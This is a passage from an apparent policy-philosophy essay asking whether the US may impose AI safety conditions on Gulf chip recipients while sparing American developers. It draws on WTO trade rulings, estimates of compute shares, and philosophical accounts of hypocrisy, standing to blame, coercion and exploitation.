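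China lost before the WTO Appellate Body in *China* (2014). The Appellate Body held that domestic restrictions had to be "real" and reinforce the limits on trade. Rules merely "on the books" were not enough, particularly where domestic users consumed a major part of the resource. But it said the lower panel, whose approach the United States had defended, was wrong to suggest that foreign and domestic users must share the burden evenly. It added that a measure that burdened foreigners significantly more would rarely meet all the requirements of paragraph (g).

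In *China–Rare Earths*, an article on the case, Bond and Trachtman read the ruling as finding that paragraph (g) itself does not require even-handedness, and they look to the opening clause to prevent discrimination. Under the ruling's slightly different wording, even-handedness is not an additional test because the paragraph already contains it. A limit on foreigners with no domestic counterpart would be hard to justify on either reading.

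The demands in premise 1 would fare differently under this standard. A duty to report would pass fairly easily if state laws count as domestic restrictions, since the largest American developers already report to California. A duty to test would pass the first stage for the same reason but might then fail as the gasoline rule did. American developers choose their own tests and thresholds, much as domestic refiners used their own baselines, so imposing a fixed federal test only on recipients would repeat the unequal treatment that the Appellate Body condemned. Washington could avoid this by accepting any testing program as effective as the ones American companies follow. A ceiling on training would fail at the first stage because there is no corresponding restriction at home.

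### Reasons for treating recipients differently

The opening clause forbids discrimination where the same conditions prevail, so a defender of unequal duties can argue that conditions abroad are different. The most obvious difference is jurisdiction. If an American developer caused a disaster, victims could sue it, prosecutors could question its staff and Congress could summon its chief executive. The US government has much less power over a company in Abu Dhabi. The chip license may be the government's only chance to set terms, which it has to do before the chips leave.

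The difficulty of enforcing rules abroad is a good reason for closer checks there, such as inspections and regular reports, but a poor one for stricter limits. A court can enforce only existing law, and no American law limits the size of a training run, so no court can hold a developer in California to such a limit. The gasoline ruling also suggests that a government should seek the other state's help before it uses the difficulty of enforcement to justify unequal duties.

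In the Gulf, the difference in jurisdiction may shrink anyway. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that American firms operating in the UAE, including Amazon, Apple and xAI, can now receive AI chips without a license. G42 and Core42 are due to become U.S. companies by April 2027.

A defender can also argue that recipients pose greater risks, such as diversion to China. But the risk of diversion calls for security conditions, because testing whether a model can help design a pathogen does nothing to stop smuggling.

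The other version concerns misuse by recipients themselves, and Washington's decisions make it harder to argue in the UAE's case. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the country from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover destinations of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology. That decision is hard to reconcile with a claim that Emirati developers are unusually likely to help someone build a biological weapon. Still, it is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the motives were partly commercial and diplomatic. The announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) mentions, for instance, the UAE's promise to match its own investments with investments in American AI infrastructure.

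The best reason to give some recipients a stricter testing duty than American companies have seems to be that their employees are likely to stay silent about risks. California's law relies on warnings from employees and protects those who give them, but an engineer at a state-linked company in a Gulf monarchy would probably take a much greater personal risk by speaking out. Outside tests matter more where such warnings are unlikely. This reason depends on a country's institutions, so it would not justify the same duty for a company in Japan or Germany. Washington can draw such distinctions, since it approves recipients one by one under the UAE rule. Even the approval for Emirati government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

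Voluntary testing could also justify unequal duties. If the leading American companies already do under voluntary agreements what a safety condition would require, the condition would only bring recipients up to the same level, and it could make sense to reserve legal requirements for companies that have not volunteered.

But companies that already test their models would lose little if the law required it, so this defense makes it harder to explain why the law doesn't. A voluntary promise is not a rule, and in the rare earths case even rules that existed only on paper were not enough. An American company that withdrew from testing would risk its reputation, while a foreign recipient could lose its supply of chips. If Washington thinks promises work, it could accept one from G42, as it came to accept foreign turtle protection programs that were as effective as its own. The companies' promises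 concern testing and oversight, and the reported terms of the September accord set no ceiling on training, so voluntary conduct cannot justify imposing one abroad.

The last reason is competition with China. Binding duties could slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on, and a defender of unequal duties may believe that the world is safer if the most capable models are American. Gulf developers are not close to the lead, so delaying them would do little to weaken the American position against China. This argument has some force against a domestic ceiling on training, which could directly hold back the most advanced American runs.

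The argument is much weaker against duties to test or report, which need not stop a training run or take much of a developer's computing power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models where companies choose to build data centers, finds that how quickly they can get electricity matters most. If so, a modest testing duty is unlikely to drive much construction out of the United States. The argument also counts the cost of safety rules to American companies but not to foreign ones, such as Gulf developers, which have competitors too. Ignoring foreign companies' costs was one of the two faults that defeated the gasoline rule. If the purpose of an unequal ceiling is to keep American companies ahead, Washington should defend it as industrial or security policy and stop calling it a safety condition.

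### How much training a rule for recipients would cover

A safety rule should apply where most of the risk is. The Appellate Body was strictest about domestic restrictions where domestic users consumed much of the resource, and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG that draws on data from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share at about 75 percent, China's at 15, the European Union's below 5 and everyone else's at 5. The Gulf states are in that last group, so together they have at most 5 percent.

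Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives a similar picture using a different count. It covers 482 existing clusters in Epoch AI's data and finds 77.6 percent of their computing power in the United States, 10.8 percent in China and 11.6 percent in all other countries. The comparison here excludes China because Washington already restricts its access to chips for other reasons. The United States then has 88 percent of the remaining computing power on MUFG's figures (75 ÷ 85, counting the European Union at a full 5 percent) and 87 percent on the count of clusters (77.6 ÷ 89.2). A safety condition on every foreign recipient would therefore leave out about seven-eighths of the computing power outside China.

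TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives far larger figures for the Gulf, but it appears to include data centers that nobody has built yet. It lists 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity for the UAE, more than the 5 gigawatts that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists for large sites that have only been announced there. The ranking credits the UAE with the equivalent of 23.1 million H100s and Saudi Arabia with 7.2 million, which together equal 76 percent of the 39.7 million it gives for the United States.

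The Gulf's share could still grow. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, the UAE and the United States are the most competitive places to build, and *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) remains fairly optimistic about the region. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11 percent of the world's computing power by the end of the decade. It lists about 23.6 gigawatts of announced projects in six of those countries, including 8.5 gigawatts (36 percent) in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If those two countries had the same share of the 11 percent, they would have about 4 percent of the world total.

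Even these shares overstate Gulf developers' role at the frontier. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. Much of the new capacity in the Gulf will also serve American companies, which were to receive four-fifths of the UAE's chips under the preliminary agreement of May 2025.

A safety condition on Gulf developers makes sense as an addition to domestic US rules but is a poor substitute for them. Defenders can fairly argue that the condition could do real good without covering everyone, because one dangerous model could be enough for a catastrophe wherever its developer is, and governments may find it easier to set rules for a young industry than for an established one. But the danger from a single model is an even stronger reason for rules in the United States, where developers carry out far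 more large training runs. If risk rose in proportion to computing power, Gulf chips would have to be fifteen times as dangerous as American ones for the two places to pose equal risk.

A ceiling on training is the hardest unequal duty to defend on safety grounds. In the rare earths case, the lower panel worried that export quotas could encourage Chinese manufacturers to use more of the minerals, and so lead to more mining. Similarly, if a ceiling led a Gulf developer to buy fewer chips, the manufacturer could sell the rest to an American developer with no ceiling. Total frontier training might hardly fall, and more of it would take place in the United States.

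### The same training run in Abu Dhabi and San Francisco

Suppose a company in Abu Dhabi and a company in San Francisco each plan a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. They use the same chips, data and methods, guard their model weights equally well, and will produce the same model. The American company is a large developer under California law. The Gulf company received its chips under a hypothetical safety condition that contains all three demands in premise 1. The company must get the Commerce Department's permission for any run above 10²⁶ operations, report to the department during the run, and pass federal tests before it releases the model.

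| Stage | Gulf developer, hypothetical condition | American developer, law of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Declare the size and purpose of the run, then wait for permission | Publish and follow a safety framework of its own design; no permission needed |
| During training | Record the computing used, test intermediate versions and send Washington the results; report serious incidents | Follow its framework; report critical safety incidents to California |
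| After training | Pass federal tests before release | Publish summaries of its own risk assessments at release; send California regular summaries of risks from internal use; federal tests only if it has agreed to them |
| Consequence of a breach | Loss of future chips | Up to $1 million per violation of state law |

The two companies' reporting duties are similar enough to be even-handed. The Gulf company might have to meet both sets if it also did business in California. The testing duties differ more. Washington could justify some of that difference if it had reason to think nobody inside the Gulf company would dare to report a problem. It would still have to explain why the American company may set its own pass mark.

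Requiring the Gulf company to get permission before it trains is much harder to justify. Jurisdiction does not explain the requirement, because American courts have no limit on training to enforce against the company in San Francisco. The risk of diversion does not explain it either, because both companies guard their weights equally well. The American company has not promised to ask anyone before it trains. Competition with China might be a reason to let the American run go ahead, but it is no reason to think the Gulf run is more dangerous. Premise 3 therefore looks correct for limits on training, on present evidence. The gap in reporting duties is small, and for testing the answer depends on the recipient.

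If the Gulf company became an American one, as G42 is supposed to do, and the condition applied only to foreign recipients, the same engineers could start the same run in the same building without US government approval. American courts would have more power over the company, but the model would be just as dangerous.

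## Whether inconsistency removes the right to make a demand

If Washington limited training abroad but not at home, recipients of the demand could fairly call the limit unjust. Premise 4 is the stronger claim that a government in this position has no standing to make the demand at all, which does not follow automatically. A teacher who gives one pupil more homework than another for no reason is unfair, but she still has the right to set homework. A critic who defends this premise therefore has to explain how inconsistency can take away a right. Philosophers have proposed several explanations, mostly in work on hypocrisy.

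### What counts as hypocrisy

A mismatch between words and actions cannot be enough for hypocrisy, because people often succumb to weakness of will or change their views on moral questions (Isserow and Klein 2017). *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* (Fritz and Miller 2018) gives an example of each. Nina believes lying is wrong and feels awful every time she lies, but is too weak-willed to stop. Laura once made a rude remark to a colleague and did not blame herself for it, though she would have blamed anyone else. She has since become considerate, and would feel guilty if she remembered the remark. Neither woman is a hypocrite if she now blames someone else for the same fault.

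Fritz and Miller define a hypocrite as someone who is blameworthy for breaking a norm and is disposed, without justification, to blame others but not herself for breaking it. A person who sometimes excuses himself and sometimes excuses others, depending on his mood, is merely inconsistent.

The United States could fit any of these descriptions. An administration that wanted domestic AI duties but gave in whenever companies lobbied against them would resemble Nina. One that used to oppose such duties but now wanted them everywhere would resemble Laura. Two agencies that wrote conflicting rules without comparing them would be inconsistent. A government is a hypocrite only if it has a settled willingness to demand from foreigners what it would excuse in Americans.

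Whether the demand is hypocritical depends largely on who receives it. If Washington tells another government to regulate its frontier developers, it is asking for something it has not done itself, which is classic hypocrisy. If it tells a company such as G42 to test its models, it is not breaking the same norm, because the federal government does not train the frontier models in question. This is favoritism, like a mother scolding one son and sparing the other for the same fault. Philosophers disagree about whether favoritism removes the standing to make a demand. Washington's position is slightly worse than the mother's, because it gains economically and militarily from its companies' success and so partly spares itself when it spares them.

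### What "you too" gets wrong and right

A recipient could answer an American demand by pointing out that American companies have no such duty. This reply, known as *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), is a fallacy when used to refute the demand. A model that can help a user make a pathogen can do so whatever American law requires of other developers, so the demand can be correct even if it is hypocritical.

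The reply makes more sense as a challenge to the speaker. Cohen (2006), in *Casting the First Stone*, distinguished three ways to answer a critic. The accused can deny the act, justify or excuse it, or leave both points aside and dispute the critic's standing to condemn it. The essay opens with an Israeli ambassador's statement that no grievance can justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen thought the condemnation out of place coming from Israel, but one can agree with him and still think the ambassador was right about terrorism.

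A country's failure to follow its own demand can also be evidence that the demand is unjustified. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, observes that young people who remind their parents that the parents also went to parties with alcohol often mean that such parties are harmless. Similarly, American officials know more than most about frontier models, so if they see no need for a limit on training at home, an Emirati official may reasonably doubt that Abu Dhabi needs one. Yaure (2024), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, argues that the real value of disputes about standing is that they help people understand the alleged wrong. But the strength of this evidence depends on why the United States has no such limit. If Congress has not acted because of deadlock or lobbying, its inaction is weak evidence about the danger.

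*Who are the global terrorists?* takes the much stricter view that people who do not apply their principles to themselves cannot be taken seriously when they speak of right and wrong. This is a reasonable test of a speaker's integrity but a poor way to decide whose warnings to heed. A recipient who followed it could dismiss an accurate warning about its own model for reasons unrelated to the model.

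### How a critic might lose standing

Cohen described two ways a critic can lose the standing to condemn others. In the first, which he labeled "look who's talking", the critic has done something similar or worse and cannot point to a relevant difference. On this view, Washington would lack standing to demand a training limit that applied only to recipient countries, since no good reason for the difference is apparent. It would still have standing to demand incident reports if state law counts as a binding rule at home.

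Cohen's second way of losing the standing to condemn an act is to share responsibility for it, perhaps by ordering it or supplying the means, as when a critic sold the wrongdoer arms. Similarly, if the United States sold chips without safety terms and the buyer used them to train a dangerous model, Washington would be badly placed to complain. This is a reason to attach safety conditions to chip sales. A supplier that sets terms in advance is trying to avoid becoming an accomplice, and its lack of binding rules at home does not make the attempt wrong.

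R. Jay Wallace's 2010 account starts from the equal standing of persons. According to the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wallace holds that anyone who blames others takes on a commitment to examine their own conduct. Everyone has an interest in avoiding disapproval. A hypocrite protects his own interest but disregards that of the person he blames, and so treats that person as less important. On this account, critics lose the standing to blame others when they fail to examine and correct similar faults of their own.

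Washington could then still legitimately demand commitments abroad while its own rules fell short of them, provided it was seriously reviewing those rules. Its record is mixed, because the administration has promoted voluntary testing while trying to overturn state laws.

Todd thinks the commitment to self-examination that Wallace describes is either too weak or too strong. If it is only a general duty to examine oneself now and then, a hypocrite could fulfill it at other times and do nothing wrong when he blames someone hypocritically. If it applies to every act of blame, a reliable person whose friend forgets to pick him up from the airport does wrong by getting annoyed before reviewing his own reliability. The objection is persuasive for everyday irritation but less so for governments. Officials spend months drafting an export rule, so it is reasonable to expect them to look at domestic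 law in that time.

Fritz and Miller also begin with equality but give a more explicit argument for the loss of a right:

1. A hypocrite has an unjustified disposition to blame others but not herself.
2. Anyone with this disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality.
3. To reject impartiality is to reject the equality of persons.
4. The equality of persons is what gives each person the right to blame others.
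5. Anyone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.

They defend the last step with the example of a son who disowns his family and returns years later to claim an inheritance. He had a right to it only because he was their son, and he has given up that relationship. Hypocrites lose the right to blame others only under the norm they are hypocritical about, so a hypocrite about lying could still blame people for theft.

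On this account, the question for the United States is how the US government would react if an American and a foreign developer committed the same fault. The order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 is weak evidence of equal treatment, because it restricted access only for foreigners.

Fritz and Miller accept that their argument also covers favoritism. In their example, Olivia blames herself and everyone else for lying, except Paige, with whom she is enamored. They conclude that Olivia has no standing to blame others for lying. If they are right, a government that demanded tests from G42 but excused OpenAI for no good reason would lose its standing, even if it had broken no testing norm itself. It would also lose standing if it demanded tests from Malaysian companies but excused Emirati ones, whatever it did at home.

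Todd finds this implausible. He imagines terrorists telling Westerners that they may not condemn an attack in Paris because they barely noticed a similar one in Turkey. He argues that the Westerners' indifference may be real and wrong, but it does not oblige them to be silent about Paris. He makes the same point with the example of a colleague named Ellie, whom he scolds for answering emails late while saying nothing to Suilin, who is just as slow. Ellie's best complaint is that he is being unfair in how he uses his right to criticize. If she said he had no such right, she would have to admit that he could not criticize Suilin either, even though she wants him to.

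Todd's objection seems right, and it fits the chip case closely. An Emirati developer who complained of unfair treatment would want Washington to make the same demand of OpenAI, which presupposes that Washington may make it. So when Washington makes inconsistent demands on companies, it acts unfairly but probably keeps its standing to make them. The argument that it has lost standing is stronger when it tells another government to pass laws that the United States has not passed itself.

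Todd holds that a critic has standing if and only if she is committed to the value she appeals to. She must endorse it and have at least some motivation to act on it. Her past conduct, including any part she played in the wrong, matters only as evidence of that commitment. Todd compares three shopkeepers who are furious about a shoplifter. Simon steals from other shops, Sebastian has tried to but his car kept breaking down, and Samuel would like to but has no car. Todd thinks all three lack standing, because whether they have stolen is a matter of luck.

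On this view, American standing depends on officials' convictions rather than on statutes. If officials sincerely believed that dangerous models need testing and were working to get them tested everywhere, they would have standing even before Congress acted. A domestic law that they opposed and hoped to repeal would not give them standing. Todd acknowledges that he cannot explain why lack of commitment removes standing, and suggests that it may be a basic moral fact. He therefore gives readers who do not share his intuition about Samuel little reason to change their minds.

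In *The Beam and the Mote*, a book on the subject, Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) also traces the hypocrite's loss of standing to a lack of commitment. He argues separately that hypocritical blame is wrong because it treats the person blamed as an inferior. He raises two objections to the equality account, which Vogt (2024) defends against both him and Todd. One objection concerns the "hypercrite", who is harder on herself than on others. She also treats people unequally, but it would be odd to say that she lacks standing to blame anyone. If state law counts, the United States is currently something of a hypercrite about safety reports, since it asks more of OpenAI than of G42.

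The other objection concerns people who sincerely believe in unequal norms. A government might openly hold that American companies should build the most capable models and that everyone else should accept limits. Under a commitment account, it might keep its standing because it follows its own principle consistently, but under the equality account it would lose it. The arrangement it favors is close to the "unfair divide" that Belfield expected critics to see in his plan. A recipient can reject the government's principle without calling the government hypocritical.

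In a later paper, Todd (2023) argues that people should criticize only those who do worse than themselves by the same standard. This rule would support a US demand for reporting duties in any country whose developers have none, if California's law counts. American developers face no limit on training, so the rule would not support demanding one abroad.

### Whether standing matters at all

In a 2013 essay, which Fritz and Miller quote and answer, Macalester Bell rejected the idea that people's own faults can remove their standing to blame others. She accepts that hypocrisy is a fault, but points out that nobody thinks people lose their standing when they blame others in a petty, mean or arrogant way. Blame can teach or motivate people even if the person blaming them is corrupt. Bell also worries that if past wrongdoing removed standing, hardly anyone would have the standing to blame. On her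 view, Washington's hypocrisy would be a fault but would not remove its standing to demand commitments, and whether recipients should test their models would be a separate question.

Fritz and Miller reply that Bell confuses the value of blame with the right to blame, since a criticism can do good even when the critic had no right to make it. They also answer her worry that too few people would have standing to blame, arguing that people keep their standing despite past faults if they blame themselves as readily as others. These are fair replies to Bell's account of blame, but Fritz and Miller also concede that standing is only one consideration and that blame can be appropriate without it. That concession matters a great deal for policy. If a testing requirement might prevent a catastrophe, its value could easily outweigh a defect in Washington's right to impose it. So even if Bell is wrong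 about ordinary blame, her view may still lead to roughly the correct conclusion about AI safety conditions.

Matt King's view, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more awkward for the United States. King thinks that people should generally attend to their own conduct before the faults of others, and that hypocrites direct their attention to the wrong place. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so if its government began with the Gulf, it would neglect most of the problem. On this view, Washington can still make demands abroad, but it should start at home.

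Washington could end the double standard either by extending the duty to American developers or by no longer imposing it on foreigners. O'Brien and Whelan (2023), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, argue that calling out political hypocrisy is worse than the hypocrisy itself, which may be a necessary and beneficial part of democratic debate. That seems too sweeping, because an accusation can also shame a government into doing better at home. Still, critics who care about safety should say which remedy they want, because otherwise the result may be less testing everywhere.

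### From blame to conditions on chips

Most of these arguments concern blame, which Fritz and Miller define as a belief that someone is bad or has done something bad, together with a negative attitude such as resentment. A safety condition requires neither, because it governs a buyer's future conduct, and the buyer may have an excellent record. A landlord who smokes at home can ban smoking in the apartment he rents out, and his tenants would be unlikely to question his standing, though they might if he told them that smoking was immoral. Similarly, Washington's standing matters more if it presents testing as a duty that every developer owes to humanity than if it presents testing as a term of sale.

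Some accounts of hypocrisy extend to demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ori Herstein holds that blame contains a directive, such as to stop or to apologize. He considers a hypocrite's directive valid but thinks its target may ignore it without considering its merits. *A Deeper Understanding of Moral Standing*, Fritz and Miller's review of Lippert-Rasmussen's book, notes that he also applies standing to praise, forgiveness and encouragement. An abstract from the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2025) likewise treats blame as one of many kinds of moral engagement that a hypocrite can misuse. If hypocrisy can undermine all of these, it can probably undermine a demand about future conduct too.

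But the effect on a recipient's duties would be small. If Herstein is right, a recipient may disregard the extra reason to test that Washington's request creates. The danger to other people would still be a reason to test. A Gulf company that dismissed the demand as hypocritical would still have to decide whether to release a model that nobody had tested to see if it could help with biological weapons.

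### From persons to states

Cohen's ambassador example assumes that a state can lack standing, a possibility that also worries some philosophers of criminal law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gary Watson and Gustavo Beade ask whether a state may punish certain offenders if it helped cause the social disadvantages behind their crimes. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard reply that criminal law differs sharply from personal relationships. Their reply has some force for export rules, since an official who enforces a speed limit does not lose her authority by speeding on weekends, but it has less when the law itself exempts the people who made it.

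A state does not feel guilt or indignation, so it cannot blame itself as Nina does. The nearest equivalents are public acts, such as passing a law, fining a company or admitting a mistake. A state's double standard can therefore be easier to establish than a person's, because observers can compare how it treats two companies without guessing at anyone's feelings. A state's commitment is harder to assess, because there may be no single attitude to which Todd's test can be applied. In the United States, for example, a president might want mandatory testing that Congress has never voted on and California already partly requires.

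Elections complicate the question further. Todd agrees with Fritz and Miller that people can regain standing by reforming. He discusses Paul, who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 to tour the world but is a devoted husband and father by 45. Todd thinks Paul may blame a young man who does the same thing, though he cannot claim to be baffled by it. Paul's reputation as a reliable judge of such matters may take longer to recover than his standing.

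It makes more sense to judge the standing of the United States than that of its president, because an export condition is a demand by the state and can outlast the administration that wrote it. A president who holds recipients to agreements that a predecessor signed cannot also disown the predecessor's record. A new president who had always supported domestic AI duties would personally have standing from the first day, but the state's standing would improve only when its law or settled policy changed. In its gasoline ruling, the WTO similarly held the United States legally responsible for both Congress and the executive.

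Judging the state over time also helps distinguish hypocrisy from a change of policy. Before it began its campaign against state AI laws, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's ceiling on foreign computing power. Calling the combination of the ceiling and the campaign hypocritical would therefore be a mistake, because the United States had changed its position on this point, as Laura did.

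### Governments that reject the rules or fail to pass them

A government that opposed AI safety rules everywhere, and asked recipients for none, might be reckless, but it would not be hypocritical. The Trump administration has been fairly close to this position on *binding* duties since July 2026, though it encourages voluntary testing at home. Critics who think this policy is dangerous should argue that directly, because a complaint about double standards does not apply to it.

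Suppose the same government then imposed safety conditions on recipients. If it justified them by the risk of catastrophe while opposing similar duties for Americans, with no good reason for the difference, it would be hypocritical. If it admitted that it thought the rules were useless and only wanted to slow foreign competitors, it would be candid, but on Todd's account it would still lack standing because it would have no commitment to safety testing. It would be openly using its bargaining power rather than making a moral demand.

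An administration that sent Congress a testing bill and lost the vote is in a much better position. Unlike Nina, who fails because of her own weakness, it would have failed because of other people's votes. Todd requires some motivation to act on a value, and Fritz and Miller require an equal readiness to blame, but neither account requires success. The effort would have to be genuine, however. An administration that proposed a bill, did nothing to pass it and sued states with similar laws would have trouble showing commitment.

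A recipient could still reply that the United States as a whole had declined to accept the same duty, which is a good objection to compulsion. An administration that lost in Congress may sincerely urge a Gulf company to test its models, and may ask American companies to do the same. It would have a harder time justifying a legal requirement for foreigners after Congress had voted down that requirement for Americans.

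### Who else can press the demand

Challenging one critic's standing does not prevent others from making the same criticism. In an example of Cohen's that Todd discusses, a Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying orders the officer gave, but everyone else can. A pandemic that began with help from an AI model would spread beyond the country that trained the model. People in Kenya or Peru therefore have as much reason as Americans to want frontier models tested. Nobody could tell them it was none of their business if they demanded testing from both G42 and OpenAI.

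A government does not gain standing merely because its country has no frontier developers. On Todd's account, a government that would leave such companies unregulated if it had any lacks standing, like Samuel, the would-be thief without a car. Governments that have already bound their own developers have more standing. California already requires incident reports, for example, so it has more standing than the federal government to ask Abu Dhabi to require them.

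The standing of a government that accuses the United States of inconsistency can also be questioned. *Casting the first stone: did Cohen have standing to condemn Israel's condemnation of terrorism?*, a reply to Cohen, argues that he lacked standing for his own condemnation, which it calls ungrounded and motivated by anger. Similarly, a government that opposes safety rules everywhere is in no position to accuse the United States of neglecting safety. It can still complain of unequal treatment if it accepts equal treatment as a standard for its own conduct.

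Third countries have an interest in AI safety but lack control over chips comparable to that of the United States. They could ask Washington to enforce a standard they had adopted, and the moral claim on chip recipients would then be theirs. Similarly, a prosecutor who speeds can still prosecute speeding on behalf of the public. But these countries would have at least as much reason to want the standard applied in the United States, where most large training runs take place, and Washington could hardly cite their interests abroad while ignoring them at home.

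## Whether a recipient's consent makes the condition legitimate

Defenders of safety conditions can try to avoid the dispute about standing by presenting a condition on chips as simply a term of sale. A gun dealer who keeps a loaded pistol under his pillow may still refuse to sell to customers who have no gun safe. A customer who finds this absurd can shop elsewhere, but if he signs a promise to buy a safe, the way the dealer stores his own gun does not release him.

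Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows:

1. The United States has no duty to let any particular foreign buyer have its most advanced chips.
2. A seller who may refuse a sale may offer it on conditions instead, as long as the conditions do not require anything wrong.
3. A recipient that understands the conditions and signs has validly consented to them.
4. Valid consent removes any complaint the recipient would otherwise have about unfair terms.
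5. The seller's own conduct is not one of the terms, so it is irrelevant.

If this works, the charge fails even if recipients and American developers are alike in every relevant way.

In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) assumes that taking an unfair share of the gains from a deal is wrong unless something overrides the wrong, and argues that valid consent does. He gives the example of a used smartwatch that he could have sold for about $75. He considered selling it to a neighbor for $20, and in the end gave it to her. An owner may sell at a fair price or ask for nothing, so Ferguson sees no reason why the owner could not validly accept an unfair price in between. By the same reasoning, a Gulf company that may test its models without getting anything in return may also agree to test them in exchange for chips.

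Ferguson holds that fraud, pressure that prevents proper deliberation, and threats to do something impermissible all make consent invalid. None of these is present when a tenured academic knowingly takes underpaid work on the side to pay for her photography. A rich company with good lawyers, such as G42, is more like her than like a drowning man who promises his rescuer a fortune.

The comparison with a shopkeeper has a weakness, because the US government does not sell the chips. Nvidia does, and it would presumably be willing to sell them without safety terms. Washington is more like a town council that forbids all local gun shops to sell to outsiders who have no gun safe. A shopkeeper can usually choose his customers as he likes, but a council needs good reasons for such a rule, which it may have.

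### Threats, offers and baselines

Whether the recipient's consent is valid depends partly on whether Washington has made an offer or a threat, and the two can take the same form. "Test your models or you will get no chips" resembles both a robber's demand for a wallet and a travel agent's refusal to give away a vacation. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* treats as the start of the modern debate, uses a baseline to distinguish them. A threat would make the person worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer would not. The robber's victim could normally keep her wallet and stay unharmed, but nobody normally gets a free vacation.

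But "expected" can mean either what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

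Using what usually happens as the baseline gives odd results for chips. The same condition would be an offer to a country that has never been able to buy advanced chips, but a threat to the UAE, which has not needed a license since July 2026, if Washington attached it to the next shipment. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objected to this kind of baseline because a merchant who raises his prices is making a worse offer, not a threat. His objection is convincing for new customers, but less so for a recipient that has built a data center in reliance on American assurances of future supply.

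Under Alan Wertheimer's test, a proposal is coercive only if it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be and gives it no reasonable choice but to comply. The answer therefore depends partly on what the recipient is owed. Recipients could point out that trade law generally forbids export quotas, but Washington would invoke the security exception. A specific promise of chips would support a stronger claim. Without one, a recipient probably has no right to the chips, so under Wertheimer's test the condition would not be coercive even if the recipient depended on them completely.

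This is too lenient toward a seller that controls the market. David Zimmerman, who rejected Nozick's moral account of coercion in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively prevents the other side from getting something better. Suppose an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute man on an island and prevents anyone from building a boat. The wages are better than nothing, but the relevant comparison is with the life the man could have if he were free to leave. American export controls work somewhat like the ban on boats. Without them, a recipient could buy from Nvidia with no safety terms. The controls also restrict chips that foreign firms make with American technology.

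On Zimmerman's account, then, a safety condition could well be coercive, but it may still be justified. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that, on accounts that define coercion without moral terms, a police officer who orders a man to drop his gun or be shot is coercing him legitimately. But the officer would not defend herself by saying that the man had agreed to drop it. If Washington is using its control of supply to force recipients to test their models, it should likewise defend the tests on their merits rather than cite the recipients' consent.

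Kiener also describes a view on which a lawful threat becomes illegitimate if it has no proper connection to the demand. Blackmail is the standard case. A person may report a crime to the police but may not threaten to do so to make the criminal join a medical trial. A testing condition avoids this objection because it concerns what the buyer does with the chips, but a demand for the buyer's vote at the United Nations would be open to it.

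### Deals that benefit both sides

A deal can be exploitative without being coercive. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She values her life far more than $1,000, so she gains much more than the seller does, but he has still taken unfair advantage of her. A recipient's large profits from American chips therefore do not prove that the terms were fair.

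Wertheimer measures a fair price by what an item would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. In the seventeenth century, John Locke similarly thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

This measure needs adjusting for chips, because the possible victims of a dangerous model take no part in the sale. Without adjustment, it would rule out every safety condition, since sellers competing for customers would drop any term that buyers disliked. A better comparison is a competitive market in which buyers also have to answer for the risks they impose on others. Sellers in that market might well still require testing, but they would require it equally of a company in San Francisco and one in Abu Dhabi that planned to train the same model.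 If only the foreign buyer faces the requirement, and nothing about its risks explains why, the likely explanation is its weak bargaining position. On Wertheimer's account, the treatment of American developers is therefore relevant as evidence of what fair terms would be.

Exploitation also requires that the stronger party benefit. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons mostly reduces a danger to everyone, including the recipient, so Washington gains little for itself by requiring it. A ceiling on training also holds back American companies' competitors, so requiring one is much closer to exploitation.

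Washington could answer that it was free to refuse the sale, and that a deal that helps both sides cannot be worse than no deal, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim. Wertheimer himself rejected this claim, as Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019). The claim also covers only deals that do not harm outsiders, and the reason for a safety condition is that the sale might harm them.

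Most of these conclusions would change if another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, sold comparable chips in quantity without safety terms. Joan McGregor argues that coercion depends on superior bargaining power, which requires that the weaker side depend on the stronger and that the stronger side can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil. A recipient with a good alternative would not depend on the United States in this way and could not say that it had no reasonable choice. Its signature would be good evidence that it thought the American chips were worth the tests. If the other supplier's chips were much slower, the recipient would still have some complaint of coercion, but a weaker one than if it had no alternative.

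But the alternative would have to remain available. The terms expected in the Gulf deals ruled out Chinese technology, and a recipient that accepted this could depend on the United States again when its chips needed replacing. An open market would also make the condition less useful, because the recipients least willing to test could buy elsewhere.

### When a term of sale becomes a rule

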